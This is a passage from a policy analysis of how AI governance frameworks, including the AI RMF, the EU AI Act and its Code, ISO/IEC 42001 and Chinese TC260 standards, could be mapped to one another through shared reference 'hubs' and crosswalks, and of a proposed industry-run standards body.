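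Dhiman's categories couldn't remove the differences in legal force, in what each document governs, in how it defines risk, or in enforcement, which ranges from fines of up to 7% of global turnover under the AI Act to none under the AI RMF. Where assessments of risk disagree, the taxonomy sensibly records every conclusion instead of averaging them. For example, a bank's credit-scoring program is high-risk under EU law because it is on a list, even if the bank measures the remaining risk and finds it small.

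There is little evidence that the taxonomy works. Dhiman applied it on paper to the credit-scoring program and to a hospital system that decides which scans a radiologist should see first. No company has tested it. Dhiman leaves to future work a trial in which firms would compare duplicated controls and missed gaps under the taxonomy with those in separate compliance programmes. The taxonomy also suits ordinary business systems better than frontier models. Larch's hacking evaluation, for example, could go under risk assessment, robustness and security, or general-purpose AI, and two people mapping it might well choose different categories.

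Taxonomies have worked at a much larger scale for the simpler job of recording which subjects documents discuss. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, piloted a way to map more than 950 governance documents to shared lists of risks, sectors and other topics. Comparing them in pairs would take over 450,000 crosswalks. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current version, language models classify documents collected up to March 2026. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that risks from several AI agents interacting were among the least covered, which is useful to anyone deciding what to write next. But the mapping shows only that two documents discuss the same subject, so it can't help Larch decide what to file.

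Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, written with Microsoft, offers three tools in draft form. The Stack sorts documents from abstract declarations down to technical standards. The Map plots them against topics such as transparency, and "anchors and hooks" show which documents build on others. The topics on the published Map come from the OECD's AI Principles and the AI RMF, so the Map isn't entirely neutral. The Stack grew from eight layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025, according to Tanner and colleagues, and users at the Brookings discussion asked for versions that stay up to date.

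The participants also warned of "anchor inflation", where so many documents count as foundational that none organises the rest. They saw the OECD's AI Principles as among the closest to a universal anchor. That seems right for vocabulary, but the principles are far too general for matching test reports. Tanner and colleagues also record a more doubtful suggestion, to map national frameworks to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the G7 code so that firms could see that meeting one of them largely satisfies the others. Existing crosswalks don't show that much overlap. The Korean guidebook, for example, has no equivalent for about a quarter of the AI RMF.

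### What the United States, the EU and China want

The AI RMF could become the common reference through American exports, without a vote in any committee. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a policy of exporting the country's full technology, "from chips to models to standards", and predicts that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards". If a ministry in Nairobi bought American chips and an American model with American test documents, its staff would learn to read those documents and might start to ask other suppliers for the same. The strategy should work better for documentation than for law, since American suppliers with European customers still have to meet the AI Act.

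The EU links standards to legal duties through the presumption of conformity, which means that a system that meets the standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the people who write these standards are to take account of international ones that are consistent with the Union's values and interests. The EU is therefore open to ISO texts but can depart from them, as it did with its own quality management standard. It doesn't need other governments to agree, because a company that wants European customers has to comply anyway. Some participants in the Brookings discussion expected European standards to become a de facto global benchmark, and complained that organisations outside the EU could hardly influence them.

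*让人工智能标准成为国际合作“通用语言”* (2026), an opinion piece in the overseas edition of China's official *People's Daily* (人民日报海外版), calls AI standards a "common language" of international cooperation. It argues that countries are moving from technical dialogue to aligning their rules, and now discuss how to write them and make them usable for everyone. Much of the Chinese effort goes through ISO and IEC. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a report from a government press conference, counts 78 standards, some still in progress, of which 29 are general and 49 are for particular industries.

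*中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are China-led AI standards being used abroad?"; 冀, 2026), from the same newspaper, reports that China has 155 registered experts in SC 42 and two of its working-group convenors (40%). Chinese experts have proposed international standards on the risks of generative AI and on securing models while they answer users' requests. An official told the newspaper that EU bodies had adopted a China-led standard on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259-4, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. Even if that is true, a technical reference falls well short of a harmonised standard. Another official conceded that Chinese companies still have trouble with certification abroad.

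All three governments also want a reference that reflects their own values. NIST has said so about the Network's work, Article 40 of the AI Act includes the same aim, and China's rules for generative AI refer to "core socialist values". Participants at Brookings disagreed about whether human rights requirements belong in technical standards. A hub that favored one side would lose the support of at least one of the three governments, which is an argument for limiting it to definitions, version numbers, test conditions and records, which are fairly uncontroversial.

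### Chinese frameworks and the missing crosswalks

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. Like the EU's Code, the second version covers loss of control and the misuse of models for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance, so it includes no test for companies to pass.

TC260's 2024 document on generative AI services is much more specific. A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draws 1,000 at random and has to get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. An auditor can check these thresholds more easily than an outcome in the AI RMF. But the 2024 document's 31 listed risks concern what a model writes, beginning with political content,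 and don't cover whether it can break into a network. Someone writing a crosswalk could match the sampling procedure to foreign testing guidance, but the criteria for an acceptable answer would have no match and probably shouldn't have one.

NIST's list includes no crosswalk to a Chinese framework, and no government appears to have published a row-by-row mapping between TC260's documents and either the AI RMF or the EU's Code. The closest substitute is GB/T 45081, the national standard through which China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024. The two standards have the same text, so a crosswalk between them would mark every row "equal". CSET's archive, which the MIT project uses, includes Chinese documents but sorts them only by topic.

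China isn't a member of the Network, so its laboratories took no part in the joint tests, but it is building other links. 冀 describes a working group with Russia that studies methods for testing large models, a dialogue with Europe's AI standards committee on testing and regulation, and projects with Cambodia and Laos. The European dialogue seems most likely to produce a proper crosswalk. Until one exists, an official in Kenya who receives a Chinese developer's test file will have no table that relates it to the Network's guide.

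### A standards body run by American companies

The next candidate for a common reference may come from the developers. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Daws names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the official who could permit such a body.

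The model is FINRA, the private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects firms and fines them. It works because the law makes most brokers join and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. If an AI body had neither feature, a company that disliked a finding could leave, and nobody outside the industry could reject a weak rule. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the move towards a self-regulation standard in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

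A body with real powers would add things the Accord lacks, such as a shared rulebook, permanent inspectors and penalties. It could revise a test within weeks, while ISO would need years. NIST would be the most likely to lose influence, since the largest developers would have less reason to follow its guidance once they had written their own. But following the body's rules couldn't satisfy any duty under the three state laws unless a federal agency first adopted those rules.

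The body's rulebook would have a serious disadvantage as the common international reference because French or Korean developers would have to describe their work in categories that their largest competitors wrote and could change. Participants at Brookings already complained that fast-moving private standards were opaque. Other countries would do better to map the rulebook to an existing reference than to map every other framework to the rulebook.

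### One reference or several

A single hub needs the fewest crosswalks, nine for ten frameworks, and a second hub adds only eight. With two hubs, the other eight frameworks each need two crosswalks and the hubs need one between them, which makes 17. Three hubs need 24. Both totals are far below the 45 needed to map every pair directly, and the extra hubs give some protection if one owner changes its text for political reasons. They also provide a check on the mappings. If two frameworks match through ISO/IEC 42001 but not through the AI RMF, somebody should read the original texts.

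The main danger is that companies will choose whichever route makes them look better. Larch could cite the AI RMF when it wanted to rely on its own experts and the Code when it wanted credit for an outside evaluation. Giving each hub its own subject would limit this. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best choice for how a company manages its AI work, because it is stable, certifiers can audit against it, and China has already adopted it. For frontier testing, the Code's safety chapter has the fullest list of what to record. American officials may dislike that choice, but mapping to a document doesn't require anyone to obey it, and large developers that sell in Europe have to deal with the Code anyway.

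The existing AI RMF crosswalks are worth keeping for American readers if someone updates them after the revision. HAIP can serve as the public summary. A neutral taxonomy is useful for searching hundreds of documents, but it needs a proper trial before a company relies on it for compliance.

A hub should not be used to settle legal questions. One participant at Brookings preferred the word "compatibility" for laws, which can differ and still work side by side, and reserved "interoperability" for technical systems and shared meanings. If Larch wants to know whether a European evaluation satisfies the Illinois audit duty, its lawyers should compare the European and Illinois texts directly.
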